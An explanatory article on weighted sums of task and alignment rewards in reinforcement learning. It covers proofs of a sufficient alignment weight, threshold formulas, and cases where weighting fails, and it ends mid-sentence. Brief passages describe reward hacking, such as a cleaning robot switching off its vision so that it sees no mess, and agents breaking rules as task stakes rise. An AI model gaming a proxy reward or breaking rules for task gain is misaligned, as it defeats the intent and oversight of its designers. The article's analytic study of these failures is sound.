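# Weighted sums of task and alignment rewards, and whether a large enough alignment weight makes an agent aligned

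## The weighted sum and what is claimed for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that its designers attach to each step. Designers who want an agent to do a job without causing harm often write two rewards. The task reward measures progress on the job, and the alignment reward measures safe, ethical or low-impact behaviour, usually by penalising the opposite. They multiply the alignment reward by a number, the alignment weight $w$, and add it to the task reward, so that the agent has one total to maximise. This is called linear scalarisation. People often assume that a large enough $w$ makes the alignment reward outweigh the task reward whenever they conflict, and that the trained agent is therefore aligned.

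### A robot and a flower bed

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door, with a flower bed in between. At each time step the robot is in some state (where it stands and whether it still holds the parcel) and takes an action. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The task reward is 20 for a delivery and −1 for every time step, up to 20 steps. The alignment reward is −1 each time the robot rolls onto a square of flowers, and 0 otherwise.

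The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards. For tasks that never end, researchers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This makes early rewards count for more and keeps the sum finite. The robot's trips are short, so $\gamma = 1$ will do. The same policy can turn out differently from one trip to the next by chance (a wheel slips, or someone leaves a bicycle on the path), so the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the ways a trip can go. With several rewards, a policy has one expected return for each. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) collect these in a vector. The robot's value vector is $(V_T, V_A)$, where $V_T$ is the expected total task reward and $V_A$ is the expected total alignment reward.

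Here are four policies, leaving accidents aside, with the weighted sum worked out for two weights.

| Policy | Time steps | Flower squares | $V_T$ | $V_A$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the bed | 6 | 4 | 14 | −4 | 10 | 2 |
| Over a corner of the bed | 10 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| Round the bed | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait at the gate | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

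The two middle columns alone do not say which policy is best. Going straight across is better for the task and worse for the flowers than going round, and nothing in the vectors says how to trade one against the other. The scalarised objective

$$V_T + wV_A$$

supplies the missing rate of exchange. Some authors give both rewards a weight and make the weights sum to 1. Fixing the task's weight at 1 loses nothing, as *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The size of $w$ does depend on the units of the rewards, however. Had the designers charged 10 per square of flowers, a weight of 0.3 would do exactly what 3 does in the table, so "a large weight" means little until one knows what it multiplies.

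An aligned-optimal policy has the highest task value among the policies with the highest possible alignment value. Of the robot's four policies, going round the bed and waiting at the gate both have the highest possible alignment value. Only going round the bed also delivers parcels, so it is the robot's aligned-optimal policy.

### Why designers add the rewards up

The main attraction of the sum is that it turns a problem with two rewards into one that ordinary software already solves. An average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the weight can move inside the expectation:

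$$V_T + wV_A = E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{T,k}\Big] + wE\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{A,k}\Big] = E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \,(r_{T,k} + w\,r_{A,k})\Big]$$

Here $r_{T,k}$ and $r_{A,k}$ are the two rewards at step $k$. The right-hand side is the value of an agent with a single reward, $r_T + w\,r_A$, which the designers can compute at every step and use with any standard algorithm. Most such algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This equation requires returns that add up step by step, and the weighted sum preserves that property. The weighted sum is therefore also covered by a classical result, restated by Roijers and colleagues, that an agent with one additive reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

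With a non-linear combination, scoring each step and adding the results generally gives a different answer from scoring the total reward. Roijers and colleagues give an example that scores a policy by its distance from an ideal point. Suppose two steps have rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0), the weights are equal, and the ideal point is (3, 3). The total reward is (3, 3), which equals the ideal point and scores 0. Scoring each step with the same formula and adding the results gives −3.03. An algorithm that learned from the step-by-step scores would therefore not be maximising the score of the total reward.

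The same trouble arises for the robot under the rule "a delivery counts only if the robot has crushed at most two squares of flowers". Whether the last step earns anything now depends on the whole trip so far, so the robot's position no longer gives it all the information it needs. It also matters when we average. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the gate and goes straight across on heads, round on tails. Its average return is 11 on the task and −2 on alignment. If we apply the rule to those averages, the robot keeps it and earns 11. But the robot breaks the rule on half its trips, so if we apply the rule to each trip before averaging, it earns 1, the mean of −6 (six time steps and no credit for the delivery) and 8. The weighted sum gives $11 - 2w$ either way. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*,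 make the general point that the order of averaging and combining can affect the result only if the combination is non-linear.

The weighted sum is convenient, but that is no evidence that it ranks policies as the designers would. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) call the sum simple to implement in their short overview of the field, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, but add that it may fail to capture the behaviour people intended.

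### Which policies a weighted sum can reach

The four policies can be plotted with task value on the horizontal axis and alignment value on the vertical axis. Going straight across is at (14, −4), going round is at (8, 0), and the route over the corner is between them at (10, −2). Waiting is at (−20, 0), level with going round but far to the left.

The Pareto front consists of the policies for which neither value can rise without the other falling. It includes straight across, corner and round, but not waiting, because going round protects the flowers just as well and scores 28 more on the task.

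The corner route falls below the straight line between the "straight across" point and the "round" point, so no weighted sum makes it optimal. It beats going straight across only when $w$ is above 2 and beats going round only when $w$ is below 1, and no weight meets both conditions. This literature calls the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights the convex hull, which is a narrower use of the term than in geometry, as Roijers and colleagues warn. Of the robot's four policies, only going straight across and going round are in this set. The survey by Roijers and colleagues gives the example of a mining equipment owner who prefers a site with a little of two minerals to either of two richer sites with one mineral each. There may be no pair of prices for the minerals that reflects this preference.

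The coin-tossing robot, at (11, −2), crushes as many flowers on average as the corner route and does better on the task, so if the designers allow randomised policies, the corner route drops off the Pareto front as well. The corner-route robot always crushes two squares, while the coin-tossing robot crushes four or none on any given day, a difference that does not appear in the value vector.

When $w$ is below 1.5, the best policy is to go straight across. At exactly 1.5, going straight across and going round tie, with a weighted sum of 8 each. Above 1.5, going round is the only optimal policy, however large $w$ becomes. The threshold weight is the smallest value above which only aligned-optimal policies are optimal for the sum, so for this robot it is 1.5. A designer who raised the weight slowly, hoping the robot would gradually take more care, would see no change until the weight reached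 the threshold, where the robot would switch to going round.

### Where the two rewards come from

Pairing a task with a separate penalty comes largely from work on side effects. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. A designer who thought of the vase could penalise breaking it, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might break, so Amodei and colleagues suggest a general penalty for changing the environment, an "impact regulariser". Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is the weight. They also put an upper bound on $u$, because an agent with an unbounded goal might accept any penalty if the gain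 were big enough. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) applies the same form to the reward at each step, subtracting from the ordinary reward a coefficient times a learned measure of how hard the last step is to undo.

In these proposals the penalty is a correction to a single objective. In 2018, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued for making alignment a separate objective, because an agent that maximises a single measure of utility will disregard whatever that measure leaves out. According to Singh and colleagues, Vamplew's group also argued against the linear sum, which they thought could not serve competing ethical, legal and safety requirements. Yet researchers who separate the task and alignment rewards now often recombine them in a weighted sum.

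Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) settled the vocabulary in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agents have a primary reward for the main task and an auxiliary reward for alignment. The experimenters score the agents on a performance function, which represents the behaviour people really want and which the agents never receive. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reused the test environments in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* and described them in detail. In one, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by going through doors and leaving them open, in eight by closing the doors behind it, or in ten by walking round. The performance function deducts 10 points for a door left open, which makes the eight-move route the desired one. Vamplew's group used these environments mainly to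 test alternatives to the weighted sum.

The weighted sum is still the usual choice. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, observe that work on low-impact agents has typically used it, and that the safety objective usually has the higher priority. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found many systems that express ethics as an additional reward alongside profit or efficiency. Singh and colleagues provide a current example in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One of their training methods adds a penalty of 10 for each violation to the game's reward, and they repeat the training with ethical weights from 0.1 to 10.

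Developers of language models want answers that are both helpful and harmless, so they train or write a separate reward for each quality and optimise a weighted combination. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) calls linear scalarisation a widely used paradigm for this and gives the same identity as above, with prompts and responses in place of states and actions. The objective usually has an extra term that penalises drifting too far from the model that training started with. The paper also describes a difficulty that the robot example is too simple to show. Someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and get a model that behaves differently from what they intended.

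### Three claims in one

"A large enough alignment weight makes the agent aligned" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The optimum claim: for every sufficiently large $w$, any policy that maximises $V_T + wV_A$ also has the highest possible alignment value.
2. The training claim: the policy that a learning algorithm actually produces with such a $w$ has the highest possible alignment value too.
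3. The intent claim: that policy is aligned in the sense its designers meant when they wrote the alignment reward.

The optimum claim is a mathematical claim about a given set of policies and a given pair of rewards, and it does not cover how to find the best policy. It is true for the robot with any weight above 1.5, and a theorem extends it to a broad class of problems. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives a version in which, if at least one ethical policy exists, some $w$ makes every policy that maximises the sum optimal for ethics. Such a policy is also aligned-optimal in the full sense, because among policies with equal alignment value, the one with the largest sum has the highest task value.

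The training claim depends on what an algorithm learns in a finite run of trial and error, which may fall short of the optimal policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) states that the agent is sure to behave in the ethically optimal way once it has learned a good enough approximation of that policy. Even a close approximation in score may not be good enough. With the robot's weight at 1.6, safely above the threshold, going round scores 8 and going straight across scores 7.6, so a training run that stopped within 5 per cent of the best possible score could produce a robot that drives over the flowers on every trip. A larger weight widens the gap between the two scores, but it also changes the reward the agent has to learn from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the exact optimum is generally out of reach for language models,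 and they measure their policies against what the available fine-tuning procedure can achieve.

The intent claim depends on whether the designers wrote down the right thing. An alignment reward is a proxy reward, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want and can differ from it. Suppose the gardener has also planted seedlings along the path round the bed. The robot's alignment reward counts only squares of the flower bed, so a perfectly trained robot with a weight of a thousand will roll over the seedlings every day and still receive the highest possible alignment value. Raising the weight to a million would not help, because the reward does not count seedlings. Amodei and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. In a toy environment, the experimenter can catch such failures by writing down the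 hidden performance function and checking the agent against it. The developers of a language model have no such function, so they must rely on human review and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which are costly and cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

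## The proof that a sufficient weight exists

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved the optimum claim in 2021. Their workshop paper, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, has the full proof, and the conference version, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), has a sketch. Researchers had been adding weighted ethical rewards to task rewards for several years, but as far as the three knew, nobody had shown that an agent trained this way was sure to behave ethically. They were concerned with cases that allow no compromise, such as a robot that goes out to buy something and must never steal it.

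### Penalties, praise and the best policy

The alignment reward in their set-up has two parts. The normative part penalises the agent for breaking norms and is never positive. The evaluative part rewards praiseworthy acts and is never negative. A policy therefore has a value for each, $V_N$ and $V_E$, which add up to $V_A$. A policy counts as ethical if it has both the highest possible $V_N$ and the highest possible $V_E$. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest task value among the ethical ones.

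The reward has two parts because some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, and a list of duties and prohibitions leaves them out. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from moral philosophy and describes how to build the reward. The designers list the norms that belong to a moral value, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action, and grade actions from −1 to 1 by how much each promotes the value. The agent loses 1 for every norm it breaks and gains the grade of every praiseworthy act it performs. A blameworthy act that no norm prohibits carries no penalty, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent any further.

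The agent still receives the two parts added together under one weight, so a big enough bonus could in principle outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm. The theorem excludes this by requiring that at least one policy reach the highest $V_N$ and the highest $V_E$ at the same time. The authors compare this requirement to the maxim "ought implies can". When such a policy exists, any policy with the highest total $V_A$ must be the best on both parts, since only a score above the maximum on one part could make up for a shortfall on the other. An ethical-optimal policy is then the same as an aligned-optimal one, and the rest of the proof needs only $V_T$ and $V_A$.

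### The argument step by step

Take an aligned-optimal policy with values $(V_T^*, V_A^*)$ and any policy $\rho$ with a lower alignment value. On the weighted sum, the aligned-optimal policy leads $\rho$ by

$$(V_T^* - V_T^\rho) + w\,(V_A^* - V_A^\rho).$$

The first bracket is negative if $\rho$ does better on the task than the aligned-optimal policy. The second bracket is the alignment gap, which is positive by assumption. The aligned-optimal policy's lead over $\rho$ therefore grows linearly with $w$. However far behind that policy starts, it scores higher than $\rho$ at every sufficiently large $w$.

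The weight needed for the aligned-optimal policy to beat a less aligned policy may be different for each less aligned policy. The environment is assumed to have finitely many states and actions, so there are only finitely many deterministic policies. For example, with 6 actions in each of 10 states there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. The list of needed weights is therefore finite and has a largest member. Above that weight, the aligned-optimal policy beats every less aligned deterministic policy.

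A single additive reward always has an optimal deterministic policy, and by elimination this policy has the highest alignment value. Among policies with equal alignment values, a higher task value means a higher weighted sum, so this policy is also aligned-optimal.

The result also holds for randomised policies. The score of a randomised policy is an average of the scores of deterministic ones, so the randomised policy can be optimal only if every deterministic policy in the average is optimal, and all optimal deterministic policies are aligned-optimal.

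In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They give the task a weight of $1-w$ and alignment a weight of $w$, and track the aligned-optimal policy's lead over a rival as $w$ goes from 0 to 1. If the rival is better at the task, the lead is negative at 0, where only the task counts, and positive at 1, where only alignment counts. The lead is continuous in $w$, so by Bolzano's theorem it must be zero somewhere in between. For the flower-bed robot, the aligned-optimal policy is going round and the rival is going straight across. The lead is $10w - 6$, which is zero at $w = 0.6$. The ratio of the alignment weight to the task weight is then 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, which is the threshold weight already found for this robot.

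Some reasonable policies, such as the robot's route over the corner of the bed, are not optimal for any weight. An aligned-optimal policy, however, is always optimal for some weight. No policy has a higher alignment value, and none with the same alignment value has a higher task value. In a plot of the two values, it is therefore always at a corner of the outer boundary, and a policy at such a corner maximizes some weighted sum.

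### A formula for the threshold

Setting the lead to zero and solving for $w$ gives the weight at which the aligned-optimal policy draws level with $\rho$. The threshold weight for a given starting state is the largest of these:

$$w^* = \max_{\rho\,:\,V_A^\rho < V_A^*} \; \frac{V_T^\rho - V_T^*}{V_A^* - V_A^\rho}$$

The numerator is the task advantage of the worse-aligned policy, and the denominator is its alignment gap. If the maximum is negative, the less aligned policies are all worse at the task too, and any positive weight is sufficient. For the robot, going straight across has a task advantage of 6 and an alignment gap of 4, a ratio of 1.5. The corner route has an advantage of 2 and a gap of 2, a ratio of 1. The threshold is the larger ratio, 1.5, so the designers must set the weight slightly above 1.5.

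Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) give a very similar formula in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. One difference is that they compare the worse policies with any policy that has the highest alignment value, whether or not it is good at the task. This is enough to prove that a sufficient weight exists, but the formula can give a larger weight than necessary. Waiting at the gate, for example, crushes no flowers but has a task value of −20. Compared with waiting, going straight across gives a ratio of 34/4, or 8.5, and the corner route gives 30/2, or 15. Any weight above 15 is sufficient, but 15 is ten times the weight the robot needs.

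The other difference is that the proof takes the maximum over states as well as policies, because a weight that works from one starting point can fail from another. Suppose the robot sometimes starts at a side gate, from which the direct path takes 4 steps and crosses one square of flowers, while the clean path takes 10 steps. The direct path has a task advantage of 6 and an alignment gap of 1, so the threshold from the side gate is 6. A weight of 3, which is enough to keep the robot off the flowers when it starts at the main gate, is therefore too small when it starts at the side gate.

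### The Public Civility Game

The paper's example is a small grid on which two agents walk to their destinations. The agent on the left is the learner, and a piece of garbage blocks its path. It can move forward, left or right, or push the garbage in any of those directions. The agent on the right follows a fixed rule of walking forward, except that on the first step it stands still half the time. The learner gets 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for any other step. It also gets 10 for pushing the garbage into a wastebasket and −10 for pushing it onto the other agent. The discount factor is 0.7, so the value of later rewards shrinks quickly.

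Of all the policies in this game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that only three are optimal for some positive weight.

| Policy | $V_T$ | $V_A$ | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: gets the garbage out of the way regardless | 4.67 | −5 | $w$ is below 0.52 |
| Regimented: never throws it at the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | $w$ is between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: always takes it to a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | $w$ is above 0.7 |

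Discounting explains these values. Arriving on the fourth step is worth 4.67 and arriving on the sixth is worth 0.59, so civility delays the learner by two steps. A bonus of 10 on the fifth step is worth $10 \times 0.7^4$, or 2.4. An alignment value of −5 matches an even chance of hitting the other agent on the first step, and 1.2 matches putting the garbage in the basket on half of the trips.

The optimal policy changes from unethical to regimented at a weight of $(4.67-1.43)/(1.2+5)$, or 0.52, and from regimented to ethical at $(1.43-0.59)/(2.4-1.2)$, or 0.7. The threshold formula compares each of the other two policies directly with the ethical one. It gives 0.55 for the unethical policy, under which the agent throws garbage at its neighbour, and 0.7 for the regimented policy, under which the agent breaks no norm but leaves some litter behind. The threshold is the larger of these values,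 so the regimented policy determines it.

The same holds in two later versions of the game, which use different numbers. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, the unethical policy has an alignment value of −10 and the regimented policy has values of 2.27 and 0. The agent now switches from the unethical to the regimented policy at a weight of 0.24, but it still switches to the ethical policy at 0.7, because the heavier penalty does not affect a policy that never incurs it. In the 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use alignment rewards a tenth of the size, and the agent switches at 5.2 and 7. With a weight of 0.71, which is sufficient in the 2021 game, the 2022 agent would still throw garbage at its neighbour.

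To check the theory, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained the agent for 5,000 iterations with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates by trial and error the total reward that each action in each state will lead to. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, the agent's values settled at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for alignment, exactly those of the ethical policy. At this weight the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282, so the algorithm found the better of two policies that differ by about half a per cent. However, the grid is tiny, so Q-learning can try every action in every state many times.

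### Finding the weight

To apply the threshold formula directly, a designer would have to evaluate every policy, which is hopeless beyond toy problems. The 2021 algorithm needs only the part of the convex hull that positive alignment weights can reach when the task has weight 1. It has three steps:

1. Compute this part of the convex hull, with the value vector of each policy in it.
2. Pick out the two value vectors with the highest alignment values.
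3. Find the weight at which these two tie, and add a small margin.

Two vectors are enough because, as $w$ rises, the optimal policy moves through the hull in order of increasing alignment value, so the last change is always from the runner-up to the aligned-optimal policy. The runner-up must come from the hull. Among all the robot's policies, the corner route is second best for the flowers, after going round, and comparing the two would give a weight of 1. But with a weight of 1.2, the robot would still drive straight across, which scores 9.2, while going round scores 8. The corner route is not in the hull, so the algorithm compares going round with going straight across and gets 1.5.

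Nearly all the computation is in the first step, which uses Convex Hull Value Iteration, a method Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the value of each state stops changing. The convex hull version keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. If the hull contains $n$ policies, this version takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration.

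A more serious problem is that value iteration requires a model of the environment, meaning the probability of every possible next state after every action. People often use reinforcement learning because they have no such model. The hull also already contains the aligned-optimal policy, so computing the weight gives the designer the behaviour that training is supposed to produce.

Training the agent may still make sense if the person who designs the environment does not control the agents in it. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) give this defence in *Safety embedding*. They argue that an agent that receives the two rewards separately can rank them in any order, whereas an agent that receives one combined reward cannot. This is a good reason for the operator of a shared platform on which other people's agents learn, but a weaker one for a company that trains its own agent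 and could install the policy it has computed.

Designers without a model can look for the weight by training agents at different weights and checking how they behave. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report that in an earlier method of this kind, the search for the weight took 85.71 per cent of the total computation, because each weight tried required another round of training. They propose training only once, with an algorithm that adjusts its internal weights as it learns so that safety takes priority, and using the final weights in the combined reward. This should take much less computation, but there is no proof that the resulting weight is sufficient. They test the method in a driving simulator with continuous steering and acceleration, which allows infinitely many policies, so the 2021 theorem does not cover it.

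This helps reconcile the theorem with a remark in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes algorithms for objectives in strict order of importance. According to that paper, there is generally no straightforward way to write such a task as a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a less important objective first. A suitable reward does exist in a finite environment, but its weight depends on how the environment works, so a designer cannot work it out just from knowing that safety comes first.

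### Several agents

In 2023 the group extended the theorem to several agents that learn in the same environment. The condition is stronger because what is best for one agent can depend on what the others do. Each agent must have a policy that, whatever the others do, is best for alignment and, among the policies that are best for alignment, is best for its own task. If every agent has such a policy, a large enough weight makes following it each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this outcome a dominant equilibrium.

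To compute the weight, the group first finds each agent's ideal policy. It then runs the single-agent algorithm for each agent in turn, holding the others to their ideal policies, and uses the largest of the resulting weights. This procedure requires that a weight that keeps an agent aligned when all the others behave well is also enough when they don't. The condition suits cases in which a few helpers are enough. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, a passer-by has least reason to wade in when someone else is already doing so, so a weight that is sufficient then will also be sufficient when no one else is helping.

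Their test case has two agents that share a donation box and need ten apples each to survive, and one gathers apples faster than the other. The ethical reward is -1 for taking from the box when an agent already has enough and +0.7 for donating an apple it does not need. With a box that holds five apples, the slower agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the faster one 1.6, so the group used 2.6 for both. When the agents learned from the task reward alone, the slower one failed to survive in 60 per cent of 50 simulations. With the weighted ethical reward added, both survived every time. Even this small game would have had more than 5 million states, but the group cut it to 18,432 by recording only approximate apple counts for each agent and the box.

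### Several values in order

A designer may also want an agent to follow several moral values, ranked by importance. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues treat the agent's own task as one more value, "achievement", which can rank anywhere except first. They then extend the two-reward theorem by induction. Suppose the order is safety, comfort, achievement. The theorem gives a weight that puts comfort above achievement. The designer adds those two rewards using that weight and treats the sum as a single reward. Applying the theorem again gives a weight that puts safety above this combined reward. The same step works for any number of values.

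The weights need not be large. The paper gives an example with one decision and four actions, which earn (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2) on three values. The third value matters most, then the first, then the second. The best action is (4, 3, 8), which ties for the highest score on the third value and wins on the first. The paper shows that the weights (10, 1, 100) select it, as do (3, 1, 4). Equal weights would also work, because the best action would score 15 and the next one 10. They would put the other three actions in the wrong order, but the theorem is only about which policy comes first.

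When there are several values, linear programming can find their weights by optimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. In the paper's example, a car must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort). The relevant part of the convex hull has 14 policies. The program returned a weight of 1 for achievement and weights of 0.75 and 0.55 for the two moral values. A Q-learning agent trained with these weights learned to avoid both pedestrians and bumps, and its task value was 6, compared with 10 for a car rewarded only for arriving. Weights below 1 are enough here because one policy satisfies safety and comfort completely, so neither has to outweigh the other.

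Computing time is a tighter limit. The authors timed the algorithm on artificial grids with one dimension for each value. These are their average times for grids with seven cells in each dimension, on a 12-core computer:

| Values | States | Time for the convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of states grows 343-fold and the time about 3,000-fold, so the extra values add computing time beyond what the bigger grid adds. Picking out the best policy and solving for the weights took less than a fiftieth of a second in total, even with seven values. If the designers change the order, they need to repeat only these two steps, because the hull contains the best policy for every order.

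Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) developed this work into an article in *Artificial Intelligence*, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. The article still combines convex hulls with linear programming, and it shows that changing the order of the car's values changes how the car behaves.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a finite environment so that the list of weights is finite and has a largest one. With infinitely many policies, there may be no largest weight, and then there may be no finite weight that is enough. Even in a finite environment, the largest weight can be extremely large.

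The condition that one policy is best on both norms and praise ensures that a large enough weight does not lead the agent to break a norm for the sake of praise. Suppose the robot's designers add a bonus of 2 for freeing a bird caught among the flowers, which the robot can reach only by crushing one square. No policy then has both the highest $V_N$, which is 0, and the highest $V_E$, which is 2. Above some weight, the optimal policies still all have the highest total alignment value, but they reach that total, which is 1, by crushing the flowers to free the bird. If the designers thought that no good deed could excuse a broken norm, this would be the wrong behaviour, and a larger weight would only reinforce it. They could avoid this by ranking norms and praise as two separate values, since the theorem for ordered values does not require a policy that is best on everything.

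The proof also assumes that the alignment reward is correct. The authors divide the problem of alignment into writing the reward and making it prevail over the task, and the 2021 theorem covers only the second part. The 2022 recipe goes further and includes a proof that an agent maximising the reward will respect the listed norms and act as praiseworthily as possible by the given grades, though the recipe cannot supply a norm that the designers left out.

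The theorem covers policies that maximise the weighted sum exactly. The authors describe it as a guarantee of what an agent will learn because Q-learning is certain to find an optimal policy in a finite problem if it trains for long enough. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that the group's first methods used learning algorithms with such guarantees, while its later methods for larger problems use neural networks and find only approximate solutions.

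## How large the weight must be, and when no finite weight is enough

The flower-bed robot needs a weight of only 1.5 because its shortcut crushes flowers on every trip and saves little time. The threshold is the largest ratio of a worse policy's task advantage to its alignment gap, so it rises when misbehaviour earns more task reward or when the harm only slightly changes the expected alignment reward. In some ordinary problems, the finite threshold that the theorem guarantees is in the billions.

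### Rare and distant harm

Suppose the robot can save a tenth of a time step on average, worth 0.1 in task reward, by cutting across a driveway, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child. The alignment reward for a collision is −1. The alignment gap between crossing the driveway and avoiding it is 0.000001, so the weight must exceed 0.1/0.000001, or 100,000. At a weight of 50,000, the expected penalty is 0.05, half of what the robot gains, so the optimal robot crosses the driveway on every trip.

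Setting the collision penalty at 1,000 instead of 1 would only move the large number from the weight into the reward. The designers would still need to know roughly how likely a collision is, because halving the probability doubles the weight required. Testing is a poor way to estimate probabilities this small. A million test trips across the driveway have a 37 per cent chance of producing no collision, and designers who saw none might conclude that the driveway was safe.

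Discounting also raises the required weight when harm arrives late. Suppose an agent that runs a building gains a task reward of 1 now by skipping the maintenance of a pump, and the pump floods the basement 1,000 steps later, for an alignment penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the flood counts for only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.000043, at the time of the decision, so the weight must exceed about 23,000 for the agent to maintain the pump. If the flood comes after 2,000 steps, the weight must exceed about 540 million. The effects of rarity and delay multiply. For a gain of 0.1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a flood 1,000 steps away, the threshold is about 2.3 billion.

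Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the threshold for the pump example, where the flood comes after 1,000 steps, to 2.7. But the same change raises the threshold for misbehaviour whose benefits last. If a single violation now incurs a penalty of 1 but earns the agent an extra 1 at every later step, the extra rewards are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. The designers could discount harm more gently than task reward, but the two rewards would then no longer add up to one reward with one discount factor, which standard algorithms need.

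### When the task becomes more valuable

In these examples the task gain is fixed and the harm is hard to see. The opposite problem arises when the harm is easy to see but the task gain keeps growing. A finite environment has a largest possible gain, but a designer who must choose the weight before deployment may not know it.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this case. Their agent chooses in each situation between an action that completes its task and an action that follows a rule of conduct. One of their examples is an assistant that receives a request for a document it should keep private. The task stakes $u_T$ measure how strongly the task objective favours sharing the document, and they rise with the urgency of the request. The conduct stakes $u_C$ measure how strongly the conduct objective favours withholding it, and they rise with the sensitivity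 of the information. What Brennan and colleagues call a fixed linear policy shares the document with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ are weights that the designer sets once for all situations. Their ratio $\theta_C/\theta_T$ corresponds to the alignment weight $w$.

Their Proposition 3 shows that if $\theta_T$ is above zero, the probability of breaking the rule rises with the task stakes and approaches 1, however high the conduct stakes are. The agent breaks the rule more often than not once

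$$u_T > \frac{\theta_C}{\theta_T}\,u_C.$$

Brennan and colleagues call the right-hand side the price of the rule. A larger alignment weight raises this price in proportion but never removes it. An agent that always took the higher-scoring action, instead of choosing at random, would switch from never breaking the rule to always breaking it at the same price. The designer can remove the price by setting $\theta_T$ to zero, but the agent then completes its task at most half the time in every situation, even when people nearly always want the task done.

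In their numerical example, task stakes and conduct stakes each run from 0.25 to 3, which gives 144 situations. People never reward the task action in the 60 situations where the conduct stakes are 2 or more. The best-fitting weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct, a ratio of about 1.4. At conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent is more likely than not to break the rule once the task stakes exceed 3.4, just above the highest in the example. It breaks the rule 29 per cent of the time at task stakes of 3 and 97 per cent of the time at task stakes of 5. A designer who tested the agent only within the original range would see a minority of violations and might not expect higher task stakes to make them almost certain.

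Brennan and colleagues instead propose an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation. If a situation has come up $n$ times and people rewarded the task action $k$ times, the agent takes that action with probability $(1+k)/(2+n)$. The 1 and the 2 set a neutral starting probability of one half. The task stakes do not appear in this formula, so a more urgent request has no effect in a situation the agent already knows. After about 139 encounters with each situation, the agent broke the rule about 0.7 per cent of the time at conduct stakes of 2.5, and this rate showed no upward trend as the task stakes rose. In an unfamiliar situation, the probability is one half unless the designers let the agent draw on its experience of similar ones.

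Later training can undo what this agent has learned. Suppose people have rewarded the rule in every encounter so far, and the developers then train the agent in a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether it completed the task. These are the results if an evaluator checks one copy of the agent at each encounter:

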